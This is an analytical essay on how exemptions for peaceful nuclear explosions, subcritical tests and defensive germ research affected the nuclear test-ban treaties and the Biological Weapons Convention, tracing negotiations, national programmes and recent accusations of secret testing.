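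That condition was hard to meet when excavating, since an explosion that digs a crater throws material into the air. On 15 January 1965 the Soviet Union set off a 140-kiloton explosion under the dry bed of the Chagan River in Kazakhstan. It made a crater 408 metres wide, and about a fifth of its radioactive products escaped. The United States and Japan detected some of them over Japan, which Nordyke calls an apparent violation of the treaty. The Soviet government replied that the leak was too small to have left Soviet territory, and after several more exchanges the two governments stopped pursuing the matter.

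The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 went beyond allowing peaceful nuclear explosions and promised to share their "potential benefits" without discrimination. Article V made this promise to countries without nuclear weapons, which in return agreed not to acquire them or any other nuclear explosive device. A country that wanted to dig a harbour with a nuclear explosion could ask for help but could not build the explosive itself.

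In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapon tests to 150 kilotons but did not limit civil explosions. Soviet planners were considering digging with nuclear explosions to divert rivers southwards, and a rule for such projects needed careful drafting to prevent weapon tests disguised as civil explosions. The two governments wanted a treaty to sign at a summit that summer, so they promised to negotiate a separate one on civil explosions as soon as possible.

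The negotiators looked for a way to allow individual civil explosions above 150 kilotons without giving either side the military knowledge that the 1974 treaty was supposed to deny. They couldn't find one, according to the State Department's *Telegram 95986*, a briefing for American allies. NTI's *PNE Treaty* (1976) therefore limits any single explosion to the same 150 kilotons. It allows a group of explosions, set off no more than five seconds apart, to total 1,500 kilotons, but a group above 150 kilotons is lawful only if the other side can identify and measure each explosion in it.

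The original protocol tied the right to send observers to the planned total yield:

| Planned total yield | Observers | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 kilotons | None | Other side relies on its own monitoring and on data it receives |
| Over 100, up to 150 | Only if both governments thought them necessary | Check the geology and the stated purpose |
| Over 150, up to 500 (groups only) | Always | Also measure each explosion |
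| Over 500, up to 1,500 (groups only) | Always | Also run seismometers on site to catch an undeclared explosion |

The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Gerald Ford praised the on-site observation as a first in arms control when he signed the treaty. Allowing observers was a real concession by Moscow, but the vast majority of Soviet civil explosives had yields between 2 and 20 kilotons, so these rules would seldom have brought an American to a Soviet site. The governments rewrote the protocol before the treaty took effect in December 1990. The new version, reproduced in the State Department's *PNE Treaty* (1976), required advance notice of any explosion above 35 kilotons. The other side then had to say whether it intended to use its rights to measure the yield or inspect the site.

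An agreed statement attached to the 1976 treaty probably did more to protect the weapon limits. Under it, developing a nuclear explosive did not count as a peaceful application, and neither did attaching test facilities or instruments to a civil explosion. Anyone testing a new civil explosive had to do it at a weapon test site, where it counted as a weapon test.

The permission was broad in other ways. Neither government needed the other's approval for an explosion. The treaty set no limit on the number of explosions and did not list acceptable purposes. It renewed automatically every five years unless one side gave notice, and neither side could leave while the 1974 treaty was in force. By comparison, an inhaler company had to justify its CFC tonnage every year.

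### What the two programmes achieved

The American programme, called Plowshare, carried out 27 tests between December 1961 and May 1973. Some used several explosives at once, bringing the total to 35 detonations. The Department of Energy's list describes 15 of the tests as experiments to develop the explosives themselves. Only four of the 27 tests took place outside the Nevada Test Site.

Planners first pursued excavation. They wanted to blast a harbour in Alaska with five explosions, but cancelled the project after years of environmental studies and delay. They then worked towards a sea-level canal across Central America to replace the Panama Canal. Their largest cratering test was the 104-kiloton Sedan explosion of 1962. They wound down this work in the early 1970s, after the official canal study ended and the public grew more worried about contamination.

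Gas extraction looked more promising. In three experiments between 1967 and 1973, companies and the government used nuclear explosives to break up dense rock in New Mexico and Colorado, and the wells produced more gas than ordinary wells nearby. But the gas contained some radioactive tritium, which customers were unlikely to accept however small the dose. By 1974 the gas work had cost about $82 million, and officials estimated that 25 years of production would earn back 15 to 40 percent of that. Engineers were also developing hydraulic fracturing, which breaks rock with pressurised fluid instead of nuclear explosives. The Department of Energy says the programme stopped at the end of the 1975 financial year, while Nordyke dates its formal end to 1977.

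Soviet officials had mocked Plowshare in 1958 as a cover for weapon tests. From 1965 to 1988 they ran a much larger programme of their own, with 122 explosions at 115 sites. It began with two purposes, excavation and oil production, and eventually covered about 13. More than half of the explosions served just two of these:

- 39 sent shock waves through the Earth's crust so that geologists could map its structure.
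- 25 made underground storage cavities.
- 21 tried to increase the output of oil or gas fields.
- 13 tried to make heavy elements.
- 10 dug craters for reservoirs, dams and a canal.
- 5 were for putting out gas-well fires.
- The other 9 served purposes such as breaking up ore and disposing of toxic waste.

Some of the peaceful explosions worked. Soviet engineers used them to close several runaway gas wells, and cattle still drank from the reservoirs at Chagan when Nordyke was writing. Five uses reached industrial practice. The canal meant to carry northern water towards the Caspian Sea would have needed several hundred explosives. Early estimates put the cost of nuclear excavation at a third to a half that of ordinary digging, but the project stopped after three trial explosions.

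At least one civil project may have been a cover for military work. In 1969 and 1970 the Soviet Union carried out three explosions of 31 to 84 kilotons on the Mangyshlak Plateau, east of the Caspian Sea, supposedly to study how to make reservoirs. Nobody is known to have used the craters for water. Newspapers later reported, without confirmation, that the military had been looking for somewhere to test megaton weapons. Nordyke, a former official at the laboratory that ran Plowshare, thinks this explanation fits the history of Soviet weapon testing, since the military opened another site for very large tests soon afterwards.

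The Soviet programme ended for political reasons. Mikhail Gorbachev suspended weapon tests in 1989 to support a worldwide ban, and his government applied the suspension to civil explosions too.

### India's explosion of 1974

On 18 May 1974, about six weeks before the superpowers signed their 150-kiloton limit, India set off a nuclear device underground. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi said that India's neighbours had nothing to fear. Most other governments didn't believe the description and accused India of developing weapons. But the head of France's atomic energy commission congratulated his Indian counterpart by telegram on the technical achievement.

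India had broken neither of the main treaties. *Why underground nuclear tests can no longer be peaceful*, an article from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, notes that the 1963 treaty allowed underground explosions and that India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It adds that Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had recognised civil explosions as potentially beneficial. This helped India politically more than legally, because Article V promised those benefits to the treaty's members.

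So India didn't need a civil exemption to explode a device underground, because the 1963 treaty would have allowed the test even if India had called the device a bomb. The word "peaceful" mattered because Canada had supplied the reactor that it believed produced the plutonium. After several rounds of negotiation, Canada ended all nuclear cooperation with India in 1976. Supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control nuclear exports. According to the group's own history, the explosion showed how recipients could misuse technology transferred for peaceful purposes.

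During the test-ban talks in the 1990s, India still described its 1974 explosion as peaceful. In May 1998 it announced five more underground explosions. A United Nations background paper lists these as nuclear tests, but describes the 1974 one as an explosion that India said was for peaceful purposes. The later tests don't prove what Gandhi's government intended in 1974, but whatever it intended, India now had a working nuclear explosive.

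IDSA sees double standards in the response. It argues that the superpowers used the 1976 treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty to establish that an underground explosion was peaceful only if one of them carried it out or helped. That is a fair description of the result, but it doesn't make India's claim more credible, because the American and Soviet devices were as hard to tell from weapons as India's was. The ambiguity did the superpowers little harm because everyone already knew they had bombs.

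### How negotiators closed the exemption

When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain resumed talks on a complete test ban in 1977, the Soviet Union was still interested in civil explosions. The negotiators settled on a moratorium on civil explosions for as long as the treaty lasted, reportedly three years, unless the parties found a way to stop anyone from gaining military information from them. This would have reversed the burden of proof, much as the deadline for asthma inhalers later did. Civil explosions had been lawful unless a treaty banned them, but under the moratorium somebody would first have to show that they were harmless. The three governments never finished the treaty, and the Soviet programme continued for most of another decade.

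Negotiations resumed in Geneva in January 1994, among many more countries than before. By then China was the main defender of civil explosions, although no government had an active programme. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country, short of energy and minerals, could not give up a potentially useful technology forever. He could also cite Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. To counter this, 41 countries led by Australia proposed in 1995 that the treaty's members record that the promised benefits had never materialised. A committee agreed unanimously, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), but the conference failed to adopt a final declaration, so the finding lacked full authority. Sha responded by quoting a 1985 endorsement of Article V.

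UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test-ban talks, describes several attempts at a compromise. China wanted to limit civil explosions to the five recognised nuclear powers, under strict international monitoring. India proposed adding any country that had already carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion, a condition that only India met. Pakistan opposed the whole idea. In February 1996 Iran suggested allowing an explosion in exceptional circumstances if four fifths of members approved it and inspectors verified that it was purely peaceful.

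Several governments liked the Iranian proposal because they thought nobody would ever meet its conditions. Campaigners persuaded them that it was dangerous even if no explosion took place. A country applying for permission would have to show that its explosion had no military benefit, so weapons laboratories could ask for money to spend years researching nuclear explosives in order to design a device that would pass.

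China softened its position in June 1996. Sha said on 6 June that his government could accept a temporary ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, and later that month he proposed that each review conference reconsider the ban. A United Nations record of the session shows that Canada told the conference it rejected the concept of peaceful nuclear explosions. Canada still helped China find wording that the others could accept, and the compromise was in the draft treaty by 28 June.

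Article I of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose. Under Article VIII, any member can ask a review conference to consider permitting civil ones. If the conference agrees by consensus, it must recommend an amendment that rules out any military benefit, and members can adopt that amendment only by consensus. The first review conference is due ten years after the treaty takes effect, and the treaty still hasn't taken effect. The United States neither knows of nor foresees any way to rule out military benefit, according to the American analysis of the clause in FAS's *Article VIII*.

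Under the final text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), China could say that peaceful nuclear explosions might still be allowed one day, while other countries could be confident that they never would be. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, an account published at Stanford, China was not entirely satisfied with the text but accepted it as the best achievable result.

### Did the permission hollow out the limits?

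The argument that allowing peaceful explosions weakened test limits starts with the size of the Soviet programme. Its 122 civil explosions equal about 17 percent of the 715 nuclear explosions that the United Nations paper attributes to the Soviet Union, and the number of purposes they served grew more than sixfold. Weapons laboratories ran both the Soviet and American programmes and developed new explosives for them. Edward Teller, the hydrogen-bomb physicist who championed Plowshare, the American programme, was also a leading opponent of test bans. His biographer Peter Goodchild argues that he used the economic case for peaceful explosions to keep nuclear testing going.

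But a civil explosion could undermine the limits only by giving a government something it couldn't lawfully get from a weapon test. If the 1976 treaty had been in force when Soviet designers wanted to test a new 100-kiloton warhead, they could have done so at their usual test site with all their instruments in place. To disguise the test as work on a gas field, they would have had to tell the Americans the purpose, place, date and yield months in advance, and do without the test instruments. The treaties didn't limit the number of weapon tests either, so calling a test civil wouldn't have allowed them any extra tests. Before the treaty took effect in 1990, they had no binding duty to give notice, but they also had no need for a disguise because they could test the warhead openly.

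Civil explosions did make it easier to exceed 150 kilotons without getting caught, because they could take place almost anywhere. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the shaking it causes, which depends on the local rock. The 1974 treaty therefore confined weapon tests to declared areas and required the two sides to exchange geological data about them. For civil explosions, the data and observers that the two governments agreed on in 1976 were a reasonable answer, though the 1976 treaty took effect only after the Soviet programme had ended. Nordyke's figures show no Soviet civil explosive above 140 kilotons.

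The two superpowers' programmes grew a great deal without undermining the limits, largely because the limits were so weak. Some supporters of a complete ban complained at the time that 150 kilotons was too high to mean anything. Under a complete ban that exempted peaceful explosions, the designers with the new warhead could have tested it only in a peaceful explosion, such as one at the gas field. The exemption did almost no harm in 1976, but it would have defeated the 1996 treaty.

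Those supporters also warned that a formal treaty on civil explosions would make a complete ban harder to reach and encourage other countries' interest in such explosions. They were partly right. Article V gave China an argument that it was still using more than 25 years later, and diplomats spent months of the final negotiations on a technology that nobody was using. But the disputes over inspections and over which countries had to join were at least as serious, and negotiators in 1977 had found a solution for civil explosions fairly easily.

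### How much did poor economics matter?

The commercial failure of peaceful nuclear explosions clearly mattered in the United States. Nuclear gas production would have needed hundreds of wells over several decades to make commercial sense, and no company wanted to commit to that. Once Plowshare closed, no American industry had a reason to defend civil explosions, whereas strawberry growers were still defending methyl bromide in 2003. The failure also gave the 41 countries their best answer to Article V.

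Economics explains less about the Soviet Union and China. The Soviet Union had put five uses into industrial practice and gave them up because it wanted to stop weapon tests. China had no programme that could lose money. A senior Chinese general acknowledged that the superpowers had found few if any economic benefits, but he told negotiators that this was not a good reason to ban the technology. Governments turned against the Iranian compromise because they feared weapons research, and they would have feared it even if the gas wells had been profitable.

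Most likely, poor returns left few people to fight for an exemption, and the military risk then determined how strictly negotiators ruled it out. If the Colorado experiments had produced better returns, the American delegation might have arrived in Geneva with a gas industry's support and asked for the same exception as China.

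## Did subcritical tests hollow out the nuclear test ban?

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty forbids civil nuclear explosions too, but it lets weapons laboratories experiment with plutonium as long as they don't cause a nuclear explosion. The United States has relied on these subcritical tests to maintain its warheads since its last explosive test, in September 1992. They also help its designers judge new warheads, so anyone who hoped the treaty would end weapon development has good reason to call it hollow. But subcritical tests are much less useful to a government that has never exploded a bomb, and even for experienced laboratories they don't seem to replace full tests. The dispute that now threatens the treaty is about very small nuclear explosions, which it forbids but which outsiders can't reliably detect.

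### What each kind of test can tell a laboratory

When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes 0.9 more on average, 100 splits lead to about 900 more before the reaction dies out. If each causes two, the number doubles at every step and passes a million billion billion after 80 steps. A chain reaction sustains itself when each split causes at least one more on average. Under the zero-yield reading, the treaty bans any explosion that reaches this point, however small.

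Subcritical tests shock plutonium with chemical explosive but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. American laboratories run them in sealed vessels in PULSE, a set of tunnels about 300 metres below the Nevada desert. According to NNSS, the organisation that runs the site, an X-ray machine takes at least two pictures of the material under shock. Lasers measure how fast the material's surface moves. Scientists use the results to check their computer models of a warhead. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which designs many of the tests, calls them crucial for predicting how weapon components and materials will perform. The tests can't directly show how a warhead's chain reaction would grow.

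A very small nuclear explosion, often called a hydronuclear test, lets the reaction sustain itself but releases little energy. Laboratories have used such explosions to check that a warhead won't produce a large nuclear blast if its chemical explosive goes off by accident. Bigger explosions reveal more about design, and a full test tries out the whole weapon. According to UNIDIR, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, physicists at an American environmental group, concluded in 1995 that explosions equal to 100 to 200 tonnes of TNT would let a laboratory study fusion and partly check a new design for the first stage of a hydrogen bomb.

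### How the nuclear powers arrived at zero

When negotiations began in January 1994, all five recognised nuclear powers wanted some kind of testing to continue. Britain and France asked for an exemption for occasional "safety tests", which France suggested holding every five or ten years. In private, the five also argued about how small an explosion would have to be for the treaty to ignore it. The Acronym Institute reported their positions in October 1995:

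| Government | Explosions it wanted to allow (TNT equivalent) |
|---|---|
| United States | Up to 1.8 kilograms |
| Britain | Up to 40–50 kilograms |
| Russia | At least 10 tonnes |
| France | 100–300 tonnes |
| China | Officially none; reportedly interested in several hundred tonnes |

The top French figure is more than 160,000 times the American one. The United States had the most sophisticated equipment and techniques, so it could learn something useful from a tiny explosion. The others thought they needed bigger ones. China feared that it lacked the technology for explosions of a few kilograms, so it publicly insisted that the treaty forbid any release of nuclear energy, mainly to block a low limit that it believed would benefit only the Americans. A limit high enough to satisfy France or China would have allowed real design work, and governments without nuclear weapons were increasingly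 unwilling to sign such a treaty.

Earlier, in July 1994, many negotiators would have accepted hydronuclear tests in return for a quick agreement. But France wanted to put off major decisions until after its presidential election in May 1995, and its ambassador threatened to leave the talks if the chairman, Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico, produced a draft treaty. Marín Bosch gave up the idea. UNIDIR's history concludes that through this delay, which France had done most to cause, France and the other nuclear powers probably missed their best chance of a treaty with a low threshold.

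In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, which removed much of the pressure on the nuclear powers. China carried out a nuclear test four days later. In June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests in the Pacific. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was pushing for the test ban to allow explosions of up to 500 tonnes, after earlier arguing for a threshold of one kiloton.

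In response, consumers in several countries boycotted French wine, and campaigners persuaded 137 members of the US Congress to sign letters calling for a total ban. On 4 August JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reported that explosions below a kiloton would do little to ensure the safety of the stockpile. This weakened the main official argument for allowing such tests. On 10 August France told the conference that it would accept a "truly comprehensive prohibition". President Clinton committed the United States to zero yield the next day.

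Britain had tested in Nevada since 1962 and had no test site of its own, so it had little choice but to follow the United States in September. President Yeltsin endorsed zero yield in October 1995, but Russia didn't formally accept it until May 1996. China dropped its own wording in March 1996 because governments by then agreed that the main draft meant zero yield.

Clinton attached six conditions, known as safeguards. The United States would pay for a long-term programme, called stockpile stewardship, to maintain its warheads without explosions, and would keep modern weapons laboratories. It would also keep a basic ability to resume testing, improve its monitoring and gather better intelligence. Finally, the president could withdraw from the treaty if officials could no longer certify a type of warhead critical to the nuclear deterrent. Russia later announced a very similar list. UNIDIR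 treats the American conditions as a compromise Clinton needed to make to save the negotiations. On that reading, continued laboratory work was one of the concessions made in exchange for zero yield.

### The undefined word

The treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but it doesn't define an explosion. Australia proposed this wording in March 1995, when negotiators thought it was broad enough to allow very small explosions. By October, according to the Acronym Institute, negotiators read the same words as a complete ban.

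In June 1995 India tried to settle the matter in the treaty text by proposing to ban any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing nuclear material with chemical explosive "or other means". This went further than zero yield, because even a subcritical test releases a trace of nuclear energy before the reaction dies out. Western diplomats ridiculed the draft, which, among other problems, would have banned a type of fusion experiment that India itself wanted to develop. India offered to revise the text with its critics but got no reply from Western delegations, which preferred the Australian wording with an understanding that it meant zero yield.

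The five recognised nuclear powers still agree that a test is illegal if it produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a campaign group. Leaving "explosion" undefined was risky, but the current accusations are about whether governments broke this rule, not what the rule is.

### What the laboratories kept doing

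The US Department of Energy announced its programme of subcritical tests, which would use small quantities of weapons-grade plutonium, in November 1995, while negotiators were still working on the treaty. The timing was so bad that some people in Washington suspected opponents in the laboratories of trying to sabotage the treaty. Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticised the plan when the conference resumed.

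The first subcritical test took place in 1997. The 26th was in February 2011, and the 27th was a test called Pollux, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. ThePrint's *US conducts subcritical nuclear test* counts the test of 14 May 2024 as the third under President Biden, bringing the total to at least 30 in 27 years. Officials planned another for April 2025, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor, and Los Alamos National Laboratory prepared a further series to begin in early 2026.

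On these figures, the number of tests has not obviously increased, but laboratories now learn much more from each one. Thanks to a new instrument, Pollux produced more data than the previous 26 tests combined. The site is also expanding to support more work.

The stated purposes are broad too. NNSS says the series that began in May 2024 supports both stockpile stewardship and warhead modernisation. Los Alamos National Laboratory says subcritical tests cover subjects including safety and ageing, but also that they have given scientists data to evaluate new weapon designs. The treaty doesn't require the United States to justify a subcritical test to anyone, limit how many it carries out or show that computer models couldn't answer the same question.

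Other experiments continue alongside subcritical tests. In late 2025 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory tested weapons-grade plutonium at its National Ignition Facility to assess how well a warhead would withstand an enemy's missile defences, according to Exchange Monitor's *Lawrence Livermore’s National Ignition Facility completes plutonium experiment* (2025). Los Alamos is also making new plutonium cores for warheads on the next generation of land-based missiles and submarines, and Congress has required at least 30 a year by 2030. KUNM's *U.S. underestimates peril if Los Alamos were to leak plutonium, study says* (2026) describes this production as part of a $1.7 trillion effort to modernise American nuclear weapons. Maintaining warheads without explosions costs only a fraction of that sum, but the total gives some idea of how much weapons work the treaty permits.

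The other nuclear powers made similar plans. France used its last six explosions to prepare its laboratories to maintain warheads without testing, and then pledged to dismantle its Pacific test facilities. Russia announced its own stewardship programme in 1996. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, proposed that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's subcritical experiments, which only makes sense if all three conduct them.

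### What the ban appears to have prevented

Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards, six of them by North Korea, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The treaty doesn't explain all of the drop, because the Cold War had ended and Russia, France and the United States had all suspended testing before the negotiations began. But even governments that never ratified the treaty have mostly behaved as if it applied to them.

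The ban has probably been a bigger obstacle to new nuclear powers than to established ones. American scientists can compare the results of a subcritical test with the records of more than a thousand real explosions. A government with no such records might learn how its plutonium behaves under shock, but would still not know whether its bomb worked. North Korea set off six nuclear explosions rather than rely on subcritical tests, and the international monitoring system detected them all. The exemption therefore did little damage to the kind of treaty Britain had said it wanted during the negotiations, one that would put "a substantial obstacle" in the way of anyone developing nuclear weapons.

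It is harder to say what the ban prevented in countries that already had large arsenals. Their laboratories can evaluate a new design, but that doesn't prove it works. Both Washington and Moscow kept the right to withdraw if they lost confidence in an important warhead, which suggests they weren't certain laboratory work would always be enough. Specialists interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. They evidently thought explosions would still teach those countries things that permitted experiments couldn't.

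So the ban seems to have made governments less willing or able to field very different new warheads with confidence. This is an inference, since nobody can observe what warheads governments would have built without the ban. The permitted work preserved existing arsenals, expertise in them and some ability to improve them.

### India's objection

India argued that a treaty against explosions would not stop the development of nuclear weapons. It said countries with advanced laboratories would go on improving their arsenals, while others would lose their only method of developing weapons. Marín Bosch, no longer chairman, similarly complained in 1995 that advanced countries wait until they no longer need a weapon or activity and then ban it for everyone else.

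Johnson (1996), in *The CTBT and the 1997 NPT PrepCom*, reports that India kept pressing for a ban that covered subcritical tests and some laboratory work. Indonesia wanted to ban all weapon testing, including computer simulation. Iran proposed closing the test sites and destroying their equipment. As the talks neared their end, India also demanded a commitment to nuclear disarmament within a fixed period.

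The usual reply is that the nuclear powers would have refused a wider ban, and the record supports this. France described the treaty from the start as a ban on nuclear tests, not nuclear arms, and wanted to develop its simulation capabilities. The United States rejected Iran's proposal because its test site was also a research laboratory. Indonesia's proposal would have made Clinton's conditions impossible to meet. Most governments also thought that checking a ban on simulations and other non-explosive work would be too intrusive and expensive, since inspectors would have needed access to weapons laboratories.

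This reply explains why the treaty is narrow, but it doesn't show that India was wrong about the effects. The laboratories kept improving their knowledge, and the countries that had tested the most benefited most from the exemption. Egypt and Indonesia would accept this if the nuclear powers agreed to language in the preamble about preventing improvements to nuclear weapons. They thought a ban on explosions was worth having even if it fell short of disarmament.

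India's motives were probably mixed. By late 1995 American intelligence suspected that India was preparing a nuclear test, and the largest party in the parliament elected in 1996 wanted the country to declare itself a nuclear power. India had reason to want a ban that also restricted its rivals' laboratories, but even a narrow ban would have closed off its own option to test. India blocked consensus in Geneva, and the negotiations there ended in August 1996, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September. India carried out more nuclear explosions less than two years later.

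### The dispute since October 2025

Thirty years after its adoption, the treaty has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications but is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries to take effect, and nine of those ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The monitoring network already operates provisionally, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection under the treaty until it takes effect.

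The US State Department has publicly raised concerns about Russian and Chinese activities since 2019. In October 2025, President Trump accused both countries of testing and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". He didn't make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions. Russia and China denied the accusation, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first.

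Washington made a more detailed accusation on 6 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He also accused China of preparing for explosions of hundreds of tons, according to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). DiNanno said China had used decoupling, which is setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Another official later described the 2020 event as an explosion with a runaway chain reaction but declined to say how large it was, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports that DiNanno also cited an American assessment that Russia had carried out "supercritical" tests, which involve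 a self-sustaining reaction, but gave no details.

The CTBTO, which runs the monitoring network, initially replied that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. On 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) said that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but that it can identify events consistent with a nuclear explosion only from about 500 tonnes of TNT upwards, roughly 3 percent of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The recordings therefore neither confirm the American accusation nor rule it out.

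China denied the accusation and cited the organisation's first statement in its defence. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), published in February by the Polish research institute PISM, noted that no other government had confirmed the charge, although it fitted earlier speculation by independent experts. In October the Arms Control Association still described the available seismic data as inconclusive.

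On 30 September 2026 the NNSA (2026) set off a large chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions. Officials told the local television station KTNV that they wanted to recognise decoupled blasts like the one they believe China carried out (*Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts*). The experiment was neither a subcritical test nor a return to nuclear explosions. In a speech that month, Kimball of the Arms Control Association said that the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive nuclear testing in 2026, though he believed it was still considering the option.

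### The tests or the line beside them?

If the American accusations are true, China and Russia broke the zero-yield rule rather than stretching the exemption for subcritical tests. Banning subcritical tests too would not have made a muffled explosion in 2020 easier to detect. Such violations would also suggest that both governments wanted information they couldn't get from lawful experiments, which would be further evidence that the exemption hadn't made the ban meaningless.

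So the more serious problem is that the line is hard to check, but the permitted tests make checking harder. They give governments a lawful reason to keep tunnels, instruments, explosives and plutonium at their old test sites. Preparations for a hydronuclear test can look much like preparations for permitted work. If governments had closed the sites, as Iran proposed, new activity there would have been much more suspicious. Germany and Sweden suggested banning preparations for a nuclear explosion, but the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Australia objected that inspectors couldn't easily distinguish such preparations from legitimate activities.

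A higher threshold would have been easier to monitor. The Pentagon wanted a limit of 500 tonnes in 1995, which is about the smallest explosion that the network can now identify. But Cochran and Paine judged that laboratories could have done valuable design work well below that limit. The American proposal of 1.8 kilograms would have allowed much less design work, but it would have been as hard for outsiders to verify as zero. A limit of zero at least gave every government the same rule and avoided disputes over the exact size of very small explosions.

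In 2023, Hruby proposed that countries send observers with radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments to confirm that no self-sustaining reaction took place. This would address part of the verification problem without ending the permitted tests. Campaigners had suggested confidence-building measures at the test sites as early as 2005, but some governments called the idea premature. In October 2026, Kimball urged nuclear powers to discuss such measures. Observers would make declared experiments much less suspicious, but they would do little to help find an undeclared explosion elsewhere. For that, governments would still need better monitoring and the inspections that the treaty can't yet provide.

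## How far did defensive research stretch the Biological Weapons Convention?

The Biological Weapons Convention has no numerical limit of the kind test-ban negotiators could argue over. It permits germ work with a peaceful purpose, and each government judges whether its own work qualifies. The worst known abuse was the Soviet weapons programme, which violated the convention while hiding behind this permission. American defence research stayed much closer to the rules, although a few secret projects were at the limit of what the convention allows and one may have exceeded it. The permission has also damaged trust, because a government accused of making germ weapons has no good way to show that it isn't.

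### What Article I permits

The first part of Article I, known as the general purpose criterion, lets members develop, produce or keep germs and toxins only for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and only in types and quantities that fit those purposes. (Prophylactic means preventing disease, as a vaccine does.) The second part bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in ...". Neither part forbids research as such, so a laboratory can do some research before it does anything the treaty covers.

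Under the criterion, the same vial of anthrax can be lawful in one building and unlawful in another. The criterion's great advantage is that it keeps the ban from going out of date. As CBW Events' report *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out, the ban covers even germs that nobody has discovered yet.

The disadvantage is that a government needs no outside agreement for its defensive research. A biodefence laboratory needs no international licence, has no cap and receives no treaty inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can call for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. During the negotiations, American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept on-site checks. Cross and Klotz's *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention* recounts that James Leonard, the chief US negotiator, called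 the convention a "gentleman's agreement".

### Why defence looks like offence

Scientists testing a vaccine need the live germ, and they have to infect animals with it to see whether the vaccine works. Engineers designing an alarm for soldiers have to know how a germ would spread. People making a weapon want much of the same knowledge and use many of the same rooms. Some defence programmes also do threat assessment, which can mean making part of a possible weapon to find out how dangerous it would be. (An exemption for defensive military AI would raise a similar problem.)

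The differences between defensive and offensive work become clearer late in a weapons programme, when a government starts mass production or fills munitions. Before that, a visitor would have to judge by indirect signs, such as military secrecy or more production capacity than the vaccine work needs. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, because armies keep their weaknesses secret and vaccine plants are large.

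### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972. A year later its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, secretly ordered a larger and more modern germ weapons programme, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. His government ratified the treaty in 1975 and carried on. The programme came to employ about 65,000 people:

- Between 30,000 and 40,000 worked for Biopreparat, an agency disguised as a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise.
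- About 15,000 worked at the Ministry of Defence's own institutes.
- About 10,000 worked for the Ministry of Agriculture on weapons against crops and livestock.

Soviet scientists evaluated about 50 agents and turned about a dozen into weapons against people. To maintain the stockpiles, factories made tens to hundreds of tons of anthrax, plague and smallpox a year. Much of this information comes from one defector, Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the West in 1992. Outside experts have challenged at least one of his historical claims, but other evidence points to a very large programme.

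Biopreparat also did real pharmaceutical work, which helped hide the weapons programme, and its civilian identity let its staff deal with Western scientists without arousing much suspicion. Defensive work may have contributed to the weapons programme too. The Soviet health ministry's large network of plague-control institutes took part in a defence programme codenamed Problem 5. Some of these institutes reportedly supplied biological material to the weapons programme, though NTI says it is unclear how often the two worked together.

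The Soviet program violated Article I outright rather than gradually stretching its exemption. This would have been clear to anyone who knew that it was making tons of smallpox for a weapons stockpile, but other governments took a long time to find out. In 1979 an accident at a military facility in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores. At least 77 people fell ill and 66 to 68 of them died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western analysts doubted the explanation, but the question stayed open until 1992, when Russia let in a team of scientists led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist. The team studied the data, interviewed survivors and concluded that the spores had come from the military site.

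Defectors did more than the treaty to expose the Soviet programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had worked at a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described an operation much bigger than Western governments had imagined. The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, and the two sides began visiting each other's suspected sites. Soviet officials denied any weapons work at their own facilities and, after seeing American ones, accused the United States of running a weapons programme.

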